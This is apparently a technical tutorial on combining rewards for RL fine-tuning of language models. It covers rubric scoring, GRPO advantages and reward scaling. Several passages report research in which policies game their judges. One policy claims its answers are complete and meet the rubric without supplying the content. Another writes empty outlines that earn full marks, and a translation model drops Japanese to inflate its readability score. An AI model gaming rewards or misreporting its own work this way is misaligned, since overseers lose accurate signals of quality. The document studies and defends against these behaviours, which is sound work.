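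Several details weaken the benchmark's conclusions. The 81.8% in its abstract is the best generative model's English score, while the three generative models average about 65% over both languages. Writing out the reasoning does not guarantee success, since one of the three scored 50.3% in Chinese and LLM judges with extended reasoning did no better than other LLM judges. Two classifiers have identical English results in every genre but one, and this looks like a copying error. The preferred English texts were also still longer, averaging 1,450 words against 840 for the others, so a preference for long texts could have helped some evaluators.

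Ying and colleagues emphasise that accuracy varied widely between genres, with one classifier scoring 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. Part of this variation is probably due to chance. Nearly all the accuracies for Chinese poetry are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that the genre had only about 11 pairs. The low averages come from far more pairs, so they are better evidence that a general score is a poor measure of creative quality.

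### Every reward still ends as one number

One objection is that the optimiser needs a single number for each response, so if the company replaces the overall score with separate scores for completeness, clarity and tone, it will still have to combine them.

It will, but it can choose how. A judge that returns a 6 has already combined several considerations, with weights that nobody set and that may change from one answer to the next. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, instead have the judge check each criterion separately, then calculate

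score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of weights

where each verdict is 0 or 1. If the company gives a weight of 3 to "includes every step" and 1 to "is friendly", the complete but curt answer scores 0.75 and the friendly but incomplete one 0.25. Both had received a 6 from the overall judge. The company can also trace each score to the verdicts behind it. The policy may still learn to satisfy the listed criteria while neglecting everything else, but at least the company knows what the list contains.

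A designer can also check the effect of a weight before training. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a reward for search agents, models that look up information before answering. It adds 0.25 times a score for progress in finding relevant information to a score for the final answer. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so a perfect answer always outranks one that scores 0. Search progress can still reverse smaller differences. An answer score of 0.6 with full search progress gives 0.85, which beats an answer score of 0.8 with none. The researchers applied several weights to 3,840 saved attempts and counted how often each weight reversed a ranking or changed the sign of an advantage. A designer can't run this check on a judge's overall score, because it has no separate weight to vary.

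Predicting a range of possible scores for each response doesn't help if the final step ignores the range. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained two reward models that predict such ranges. When the ranges were ignored, the models scored the harmful response higher on 30.5% and 32.1% of the jailbreaks, worse than the standard model's 25.1%. The researchers then scored each response by the 1st percentile of its range. A helpful but harmful response has a wide range because the two groups of annotators would rate it so differently, so its 1st percentile is very low. This method reduced the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points for one model and stayed the same for the other.

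*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) allows the predicted distribution of scores to have several peaks, which would suit an answer that most customers rate 10 and the rest rate 0. However, its standard training reward is the mean of that distribution, which is again 6 for the long answer in the earlier table. To protect the minority who rate the answer 0, a designer would have to choose a different summary, such as a low percentile.

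### What a weighted sum can miss

Researchers have debated whether a single reward can represent several goals. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They argued that a scalar reward (a single number) can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that weighted combinations cannot achieve some good compromises between objectives.

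The two groups of customers show why. Suppose the medium answer is slightly worse than before, so that everyone rates it 4.5. If the company gives the first group's rating a weight of w and the second group's a weight of 1 − w, the scores are

long: 10w

medium: 4.5

terse: 10 × (1 − w)

Whatever the weight w, either the long or the terse answer scores at least 5, so the medium answer never wins, even though it is the only one both groups find tolerable. No other answer is better for one group without being worse for the other. Options with this property form the Pareto front, and a weighted sum can't select an option where the front curves inwards, as it does here. The same problem arises if the two ratings measure accuracy and readability instead of the preferences of two customer groups.

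If the company used the lower of the two ratings as its reward, the medium answer would get 4.5 and the others 0. This reward is still a single number, so the example shows a limit of weighted sums, not of scalar rewards in general.

The best choice also depends on whether the company cares about average ratings or individual answers. A policy that gives a long answer half the time and a terse one otherwise earns an average rating of 5 from each group, which is better than the medium answer's 4.5. But customers rate each of those answers either 10 or 0, so a company that wants every answer to be usable should still prefer the medium one.

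Vamplew and colleagues also point out that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering, in which a second objective only breaks ties in the first. This is true when both objectives vary continuously, but it seldom matters for a reward built from grades. If correctness is 0 or 1 and style runs from 0 to 10, then 11 × correctness + style always scores a correct answer above an incorrect one.

Much of the exchange concerns animal behaviour and artificial general intelligence, so it doesn't settle how to score a support answer. Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments are more useful here. Separate objectives make it easier to find which trade-off led to a bad result and to change priorities later. If the company decides that friendliness matters less than it thought, it can recalculate every saved answer's reward from the separate verdicts. With only overall scores, it would have to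 judge all the answers again. Either way, it would need to retrain the policy.

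## Scoring quality by separate criteria

The support company can give its judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria to check one by one, instead of asking for an overall score.

### Writing the criteria

The company first names the dimensions it cares about, such as completeness, accuracy, concision and tone. These are still too vague to score. The criterion "the answer is complete" leaves the judge to decide what a complete answer contains, just as the overall score did.

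*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) asks for criteria that are atomic, self-contained and non-overlapping. An atomic criterion checks a single requirement, so "tells the customer to change the setting and save it" should be split into two. A self-contained criterion includes the facts needed to judge it, such as the menu page where the setting is, so the judge doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge of routers. If two criteria overlap, the same feature of an answer is rewarded twice and counts for more than the company intended.

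A rubric for the router question could look like this.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that the setting is on the "Wireless" page of the router's menu | +3 |
| Tells the customer to save the new setting | +3 |
| Explains how to check that the connection now holds | +1 |
| Is polite | +1 |
| Makes a claim that contradicts the support record | −3 |
| Repeats something it has already said | −1 |

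The criteria leave out naming the right setting because the correctness program already checks that. The size of the weights follows Fu and colleagues' scale, in which 3 means a core need, 2 a significant issue and 1 a matter of polish.

The judge should mark a negative criterion as true when the fault is present, but careless wording can make this difficult. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reprints an example from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The criterion has a weight of −5 and begins "Does not advise on seeking professional help", so the judge must answer "true" when the advice is missing. A judge that reverses the answers will reward responses that omit the advice.

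Criteria that list examples can also let incomplete answers pass. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tell their judges that one of the examples after "such as" is enough. Under that rule, a criterion asking for "the steps, such as opening the menu and saving the setting" would pass an answer that never mentions saving.

A company with thousands of prompts will probably have a language model write the rubrics, and asking the model only once for a rubric can miss whole dimensions of quality. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. A generic rubric gave the most weight to listing all the companies, and an answer that superficially covered famous names passed. Fu and colleagues instead ask the model for criteria from five roles: a user, a domain expert,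 an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. The combined rubric rewarded an answer for admitting that the request was impractical and proposing a narrower one. In GRPO training, rubrics from several roles beat the best single-role rubrics by 1.7 points on BiGGen Bench, a test of open-ended tasks, and by 3.4 points on the harder part of HealthBench.

Fu and colleagues remove only criteria with identical wording, arguing that a requirement several roles mention is probably important. But the number of paraphrases then affects a requirement's weight, so a company that wants to control the weights should merge the paraphrases and set the weight itself.

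### Turning verdicts into a reward

Mahmoud and colleagues convert the judge's verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / sum of the sizes of all weights

Wang and colleagues use a version that subtracts the faults and divides only by the positive weights:

reward = (weights of positive criteria met − sizes of negative weights incurred) / sum of positive weights

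In the router rubric, the positive weights sum to 8 and the negative weights sum to −4. Here are four answers scored under both formulas.

| Answer | Positive weights met | Faults | First formula | Second formula | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, but omits saving | 4 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | +0.35 |
| Has both steps, but is curt | 6 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.75 | +1.27 |
| Friendly, has both steps, but is repetitive and makes a false claim | 7 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.38 | −0.12 |
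| Apologises at length and repeats itself | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | −1.50 |

GRPO's advantages are the same with either formula, because for this rubric the first reward equals one-third plus two-thirds of the second. The choice matters when the company adds other rewards, because the second formula spreads the answers' rewards further apart. It can also produce negative rewards, which would break the relative length rescaling described earlier. Dividing by the total weight keeps a prompt with twenty criteria on the same 0-to-1 range as one with six, though the two prompts may still influence training unequally.

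A judge can give a separate verdict on each criterion in a single call, as Mahmoud and colleagues had their judges do. When they compared this with grading each criterion in isolation on a set of medical answers, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

### Rubrics against a single grade

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known direct comparison of rubric rewards with Likert scores, where a judge gives the whole response one grade on a fixed scale. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites the earlier paper's results as relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

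A relative gain of 31% would raise a score from 0.30 to about 0.39, and "up to" means that these are the best results rather than typical ones. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so it probably favours a model that has learned to satisfy rubrics. GPQA-Diamond doesn't use rubrics, so its smaller gain is better evidence of improvement that doesn't depend on how answers are graded.

### When the judge credits missing content

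A rubric is still a proxy reward, and the judge can be wrong about whether an answer meets a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much a policy gains from such mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded saved responses against the same rubrics, but these grades were not used in the reward.

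Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. The table also gives each judge's agreement with the panel's majority before training.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel | New credits rejected by panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
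| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Even with an agreement rate of 83%, by the end of the medical run almost two-thirds of the policy's newly earned reward was for content that the panel couldn't find. Training concentrates on the judge's mistakes because exploiting them is often easier than making real improvements. Larger policies had the same problem. In the same medical setting, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

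The rising share could partly reflect a slowdown in learning, because once a policy runs out of real improvements, accidental credits make up more of its new credits. But HealthBench scores, which came from a different judge, show that quality also fell. The medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25%). The policy trained with the strong judge still scored 0.316 at step 450.

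Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the judge had accepted part of a compound requirement. In 34.6%, it had treated something the response only implied as stated. In the remaining 29.4%, it had matched too loosely, accepting a related idea or the right general topic. In the router example, the judge would make these mistakes by giving full credit for changing the setting without saving it, assuming the customer will know to save it, or accepting advice about any wireless setting.

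GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore reduces all three, while atomic criteria should mainly help with compound requirements.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running a panel of three frontier models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten responses to each question. Then they calculate how probable the policy finds those responses with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

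gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the two averages are −1.4 and −1.0, the gap is −0.4, and the rubric makes each token about 1.5 times as likely on (geometric) average. As the gap approaches zero, the policy becomes more likely to write without seeing the rubric what it would have written after seeing it.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of when that reward peaked. The weak judges' reward did not indicate when to stop training, because it was still at or near its maximum at the end.

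The gap can show that a policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but not that the criteria are wrong. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, even though that run produced the clearest evidence of a flawed rubric.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

For that run, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities without the rubric.

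| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness was the only criterion that improved, while the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. With a stronger training judge, ratings still fell, but by less. In science, the overall rating fell by 1.65 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B.

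The likely cause is that the rubrics left out many of the ways an answer can fail. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain but can't foresee every way it might mislead or ramble.

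The answers may not have been as much worse as these results suggest, for two reasons. First, the judges without the rubric were still told to score a response with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter and fully accurate one, so the 78.4% may partly reflect the prompt's emphasis on brevity and accuracy. Second, the scale for factual correctness counted errors, and five or more earned the lowest rating. As the model satisfied more inclusion criteria, it made more claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The model may therefore not have become less accurate per claim, although a customer who receives three false statements instead of one is still worse off.

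The overall rating also fell much less on HealthBench prompts, from 4.64 to 4.41. In those prompts' rubrics, 22.5% of the weight is for avoiding faults. The smaller decline would fit the researchers' explanation if the prompts were otherwise alike, but the policy hadn't trained on the HealthBench prompts or their rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with a different balance of criteria, and they ran each setup only once, so the link between rubric balance and quality loss remains a correlation.

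The router rubric gives a third of its weight to avoiding faults, more than either collection does, though that third covers only two faults.

### Answers that claim to be correct

A policy can also tell the judge that its answer is good. Wang and colleagues observed this in a model that they first fine-tuned on answers from a larger model and then trained with GRPO on science questions. The larger model had seen each question's rubric and been told to maximise the score. During reinforcement learning, the smaller model increasingly described its answers as complete and correct without supplying what the rubric required. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, it wrote that the derivation was present and that the answer had at least 7,000 words and met the rubric's criteria. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave it full marks.

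After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the responses for such claims. Wang and colleagues told the same judge to regrade the flagged responses, giving no credit for claims alone and quoting the supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. The mean score over all 4,096 responses fell from 0.83 to 0.42, then to 0.40 after they removed credit where the quotation was missing from the response, was only a heading or only asked for an answer.

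In a second run, the larger model's instructions no longer mentioned maximising the score. The smaller model learned a different trick and wrote outlines of answers. One outline contained instructions to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, but included neither the example nor the discussion, and it got 30 out of 30. Regrading lowered that run's mean score from 0.68 to 0.36.

Starting reinforcement learning from a model trained in a different way seemed to prevent the claims. In this training, the larger model guided the smaller one token by token on the smaller model's own responses. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of responses, and regrading lowered the mean score from 0.894 to 0.889. This small drop doesn't show that the stricter instructions are fair to honest answers, because nearly all of these responses kept their original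 scores.

The support company can adopt the quotation rule from the start. For the criterion about saving the setting, the judge would have to copy the sentence that tells the customer to save, and a short program would check that it appears in the answer. Most of the correction came from the new instructions rather than the program, but the program takes almost no resources. Some criteria, such as politeness, need to be exempt from the rule because they apply to the answer as a whole.

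### When every answer gets full marks

In the run with the false claims, all eight responses to a prompt received full marks in 41.2% of groups. The rubric can't rank the responses in these groups, so any other term in the reward determines the update, as the per-word bonus did in tied groups.

When every answer in a group gets a perfect score, the answers may all be good, the rubric may be too easy or the judge may be too generous. Someone should read a sample of these groups before changing anything, because each cause calls for a different response. If the answers are good, the company can drop the prompt from training. If they clearly differ in quality, the rubric needs a criterion that separates them. In Wang and colleagues' run, many of the full marks were undeserved, and adding harder criteria would have given the policy more things to claim.

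### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) makes the shortcut less reliable by removing a random fraction f of a prompt's criteria at each step, keeping at least three, and calculating the reward from the rest. All responses to the prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, since otherwise GRPO would compare scores based on different criteria. The judge still checks every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

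Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout only scales a response's average lead over its group by 1 − f. It mainly adds noise, and it adds more when the lead depends on a few heavily weighted criteria. Suppose one response is four weighted points ahead of its group on a single criterion, while another is one point ahead on each of four. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of staying, both leads average two points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra noise slows the learning of tricks that exploit one criterion, though they offer this only as an intuition.

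They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to prompts not used in training, and the table shows Claude's scores for the largest model.

| Test and training rubric | Best score | Mean, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
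| ResearchQA, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. A team that could recognise the peak would score higher by stopping there with the full rubric (67.5) than by continuing to train with dropout (57.4). The method is therefore most useful to teams that can't afford a stronger judge during training. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best in most settings, but dropping 60% gave a slightly worse result than the full rubric on HealthBench-Hard. Yang and colleagues ran each condition once.

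Paraphrased criteria weaken the method. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. A version called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar meanings and removes them together, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. This version further improved the scores given by the stronger judge at every model size.

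The router rubric has only six criteria, so removing half of them would often leave false claims without a penalty. It may be sensible to always keep the criterion that penalizes false claims, though the published runs dropped criteria at random.

### Attacking the rubric before training

A team can also look for loopholes before the policy learns to exploit them. The method in *Rubric Armor* alternates between attacking the rubric and repairing it, with language models in every role. The attacker writes a response that should satisfy the rubric despite a serious defect. If the judge gives it full marks and a separate quality judge confirms the defect, a repair model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the response now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row bring no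 change.

In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer was Paris. An answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks, so the revised rubric also checked the continent. Someone trying to exploit the router rubric might write a polite answer that includes both steps but first tells the customer to restore the factory settings, which would erase their password. None of the six criteria penalises this instruction unless the support record happens to contradict it.

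Yang and colleagues found that the repaired rubrics scored the better of two responses higher in 77.1% of pairs, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing the bad answers. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

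The researchers then used rubrics for 2,000 prompts to train three small policies. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. Some margins were small, such as 72.05 against 71.62 on BiGGen Bench for the 7-billion-parameter policy. If the quality judge wrongly labels a harmless feature as a defect, the repair will add a bad criterion.

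### Questions that have no supported answer

Rubrics can also fail when the honest answer is that nobody knows. *ImpossibleRubrics* tests this with questions that call for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. A language model writes a rubric for each question, and an attacker writes an answer designed to score well on it. The rubric fails if a checking model finds that this answer claims more than the evidence supports, and the answer still scores at least as high as an honest one.

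One question asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence gives no such probability and includes no trials that tested whether the drug prevents infection. One criterion in a generated rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", as if the absence of trials proved that the drug has no effect. The attacker's confident answer of 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

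Rubrics written by eleven models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 questions, depending on the model. The failure rates were 36% to 98% on 45 questions that Qin and colleagues selected because earlier rubrics had failed on them. Rubrics based on a written statement of what the evidence permits failed on none of the 45. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped less, with failure rates of 22%, 36% and 49%.

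The failure rate depends heavily on which model does the checking. When Qin and colleagues changed only the checker for the same set of 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, the rate rose from 33% with Claude Opus 5 to 67% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. The benchmark is therefore better for finding bad rubrics than for estimating how common they are.

The equivalent case for the support company is a fault with no confirmed solution in its records. A standard rubric that rewards naming a setting would score a confident guess above an honest referral to a technician. The company should write separate criteria for these cases and test them on both guesses and referrals. It should also test them on questions with known solutions, so that the policy can't earn reward by referring every customer.

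### An overall judgement outside the reward

The company can still use an overall score to catch faults the rubric doesn't cover. A judge from a different model family, which isn't shown the rubric, can regularly compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The judge should see each pair in both orders, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparisons, to cancel any preference for the first or second answer.

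If the rubric score rises while this judge picks the old answers more and more often, someone should read the pairs on which the two disagree. The judge may be wrong, because it has biases, including about length. But the reader might also find that every router answer now ends with three disclaimers, and the company could then add a negative criterion for unnecessary warnings.

The overall score should not be part of the reward, even as a small extra term. If the policy is trained to raise it, the policy may learn to exploit this judge too, and the company would need another judge to detect this.

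## What happens when rewards on different scales are added

The support company now has three rewards: a rubric score from the judge, a correctness check and a format check. The simplest way to combine them is to add them, each with a weight of 1. Even with equal weights, one reward can determine nearly every update.

### Stated weight and effective weight

Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, a reward affects training only through the differences it creates between responses to the same prompt. The standard deviation measures the size of those differences. Hence

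effective weight = stated weight × standard deviation

Suppose the company leaves the rubric score in points. The four router answers scored earlier have totals of 4, 6, 3 and 0, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so 2 is a realistic standard deviation for the rubric score. Correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the answers are right, and format has a standard deviation of 0.1 when 99% of answers comply. If the three rewards are uncorrelated, their variances add up to 4.26, so their sum has a standard deviation of 2.06.

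| Reward | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of variance | Correlation with advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 2 | 4 | 94% | 0.97 |
| Correctness | 0.5 | 0.25 | 6% | 0.24 |
| Format | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.05 |

Each correlation is the reward's standard deviation divided by 2.06. The advantages depend almost entirely on the judge's scores. If those scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher total than a randomly chosen correct one 36% of the time. Without a correctness reward, this would happen 50% of the time.

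When correctness was the only reward, a correct answer in a half-correct group had an advantage of +1 and a wrong one had −1. With the judge's score added, GRPO divides by a standard deviation of 2.06 instead of 0.5, so correctness contributes only ±0.24 to the advantage, even though its weight hasn't changed.

The format reward's low standard deviation is less worrying. It is low because the policy already follows the format almost every time, and it would rise to 0.5 if compliance fell to 50%.

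The size of a point is arbitrary, so the judge doesn't deserve most of the influence just because it finds the largest differences between answers. Choosing a different scale can reverse the company's priorities. If the rubric's author had written weights of 30 and 10 instead of 3 and 1, the verdicts would be the same, but the judge would account for 99.9% of the variance. Dividing the points by the router rubric's maximum of 8 would reduce the judge's standard deviation to 0.25, and correctness would then account for 78% of the variance.

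*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes the same risk in adding rubric verdicts of 0 or 1 to a reward model's unbounded scores, where the component with the larger range can outweigh a smaller but critical one. But range is only a rough guide to a component's influence. If a judge scores answers from 1 to 10 but gives half of them a 7 and half an 8, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as correctness.

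The company also has to measure the standard deviation within groups. If the policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the batch but zero within every group, so correctness has no influence. The standard deviation also changes during training. Once the policy gets 90% of answers right on a typical prompt, the standard deviation of correctness falls to 0.3, so correctness has less influence even though one answer in ten is still wrong.

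### When the rewards are related

The table assumes that the rewards are uncorrelated, but real ones rarely are. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, give a formula for the general case:

correlation of reward i with the advantage = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σᵢ × σ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i after its stated weight is applied, σ is the standard deviation of the sum, and Xᵢ is the sum of the covariances of reward i with all the other rewards.

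The proof starts from the advantage, which is the summed reward minus a constant, divided by σ. Its covariance with reward i is therefore the sum's covariance with reward i, divided by σ. The sum's covariance with reward i is σᵢ², from reward i itself, plus Xᵢ, from the other rewards. Dividing the advantage's covariance with reward i by σᵢ gives their correlation, because the advantage has a standard deviation of 1. The theorem assumes an infinitely large group, but the same formula holds for a small group when computed with that group's own variances and covariances.

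The covariance term can change the sign of the result. Suppose correct answers tend to be curt and score lower on the rubric, with a correlation of −0.3 between correctness and the judge's score. Their covariance is −0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = −0.3, and the variance of the sum falls to 3.66. The correlation between correctness and the advantage is then

(0.25 − 0.3) / (0.5 × 1.91) = −0.05

On average, the update now slightly favours wrong answers, even though the reward function gives a point for every correct one. With these standard deviations, this happens whenever the correlation is below −0.25.

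If the correlation between correctness and the judge's score were +0.3, correctness would have a correlation of 0.50 with the advantage, up from 0.24. Correctness itself would contribute no more than before. The increase would come from the judge's preference for correct answers, and most of it would disappear if the policy later found wrong answers that the judge liked. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that positively correlated rewards strengthen each other's correlation with the total even after they are put on the same scale.

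Covariances also affect the size of all the advantages in a group. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the summed reward, and *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the variance of that sum is the total of every variance and covariance among the rewards. In the paper's example, two of three rewards are almost perfectly correlated, but the third varies so much more that it alone supplies 91.1% of the total, so it largely determines how strongly the group updates the policy. The paper's method replaces the divisor with one based on correlations but doesn't change the summed reward, so a reward that dominates the ranking of responses within a group still does.

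### A bandit with three noisy rewards

Ichihara and colleagues first tested the effect on a bandit problem, in which a policy repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and learns which gives the most reward. They used 50 arms, each with a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each choice returned three rewards, which were the hidden value plus noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. They then subtracted a tenth of the noisiest reward from the middle one to make the two conflict.

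GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, had the same difficulty. This is expected, because dividing every advantage in a group by the same number doesn't change which reward dominates. MO-GRPO, which divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding the rewards together, found better arms sooner.

On average, all three rewards favour the same arms, so the policy's difficulty was noise rather than conflict between goals. If it tries every arm equally often, differences between the arms account for only about 9% of the variance of the plain sum, compared with about 84% after rescaling. The test favoured rescaling because the reward with the smallest variance was also the most reliable. If the most variable reward had been the most reliable, equalising the scales would have increased the share of the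 variance due to noise.

### Translations without any Japanese

In the translation experiments, Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese. They added two rewards that a designer might plausibly combine, BLEURT for accuracy and jReadability for readability. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained model's translations with the original model's. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

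| Method | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and made the translations worse. On the test texts, the readability of Llama's translations varied 2.4 to 3.4 times as much as their accuracy, depending on the type of text, even though both scores in the table lie between 0 and 1. If the ratio within groups is about 3 and the rewards are uncorrelated, readability accounts for 90% of the variance of their sum.

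The policy learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. Given a sentence about how technology has changed people's lives, the model trained with GRPO produced a simple English paraphrase. The paraphrase scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, a total of 1.56. The MO-GRPO model's Japanese translation scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09. The Japanese translation would have scored higher only if accuracy had been given about five times the weight of readability.

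Rescaling doesn't correct the faulty readability score, but it removes the English paraphrase's large lead. In a group with only these two outputs, MO-GRPO would give each a total advantage of zero, since one scores higher on accuracy and the other on readability. Over many groups, removing that lead was apparently enough to keep the policy writing Japanese.

An experiment with English-to-Chinese translation compares rescaling the rewards with correcting the readability reward itself. The original Llama model failed to answer in Chinese 14.7% of the time. This rose to 68.7% under GRPO and 70.7% under Dr. GRPO, but fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO, which rescales the rewards. When the readability reward included a large penalty for output in any other language, the rate was 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO. GPT-4o-mini preferred GRPO's translations to the original model's in 33.2% of comparisons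 without the penalty and 71.5% with it. For MO-GRPO, the figures were 71.7% and 74.0%. Adding the penalty helped GRPO about as much as rescaling did, and rescaling brought little further improvement once the penalty was in place.

A large scale can also be useful when a designer wants one failure to outweigh everything else. For example, the penalty set the readability score to its worst value, 10, while Llama's scores usually varied by about 1 to 1.5 points on most types of text.

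The other results vary more. GRPO lowered accuracy from 0.66 to 0.62 with Sarashina, a model made for Japanese, but by only 0.02 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama and not at all with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Despite Sarashina's loss of accuracy, GPT-4o-mini preferred the GRPO-trained version's translations to the original model's 66.0% of the time. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MO-GRPO left accuracy at 0.67 and raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.67, but won 88.8% of comparisons. Neither reward can explain so large a margin, so the win rates must also reflect something else.

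The researchers also tried dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation that they had measured in advance. This prevented the problem too, which is good evidence that the difference in scale caused it. However, designers don't always want rewards to have equal influence. In a test of general instruction following, one reward tended to favour long answers and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO training barely changed Qwen's scores on these rewards, which went from 5.55 to 5.51 and from 0.42 to 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting goals, but a company might reasonably want more improvement from a training run.

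### Equal weights and a tenfold difference

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) measured this more directly. It trained language models on mathematics without giving them the correct answers, using two rewards that each had a stated weight of 0.5. The first was the share of responses in the group with the same final answer, plus a small bonus for format. The second was self-certainty, which is high when the model assigns most of its probability to a few possible next tokens. The share of matching answers lies between 0 and 1, while self-certainty depends on the size of the model's vocabulary.

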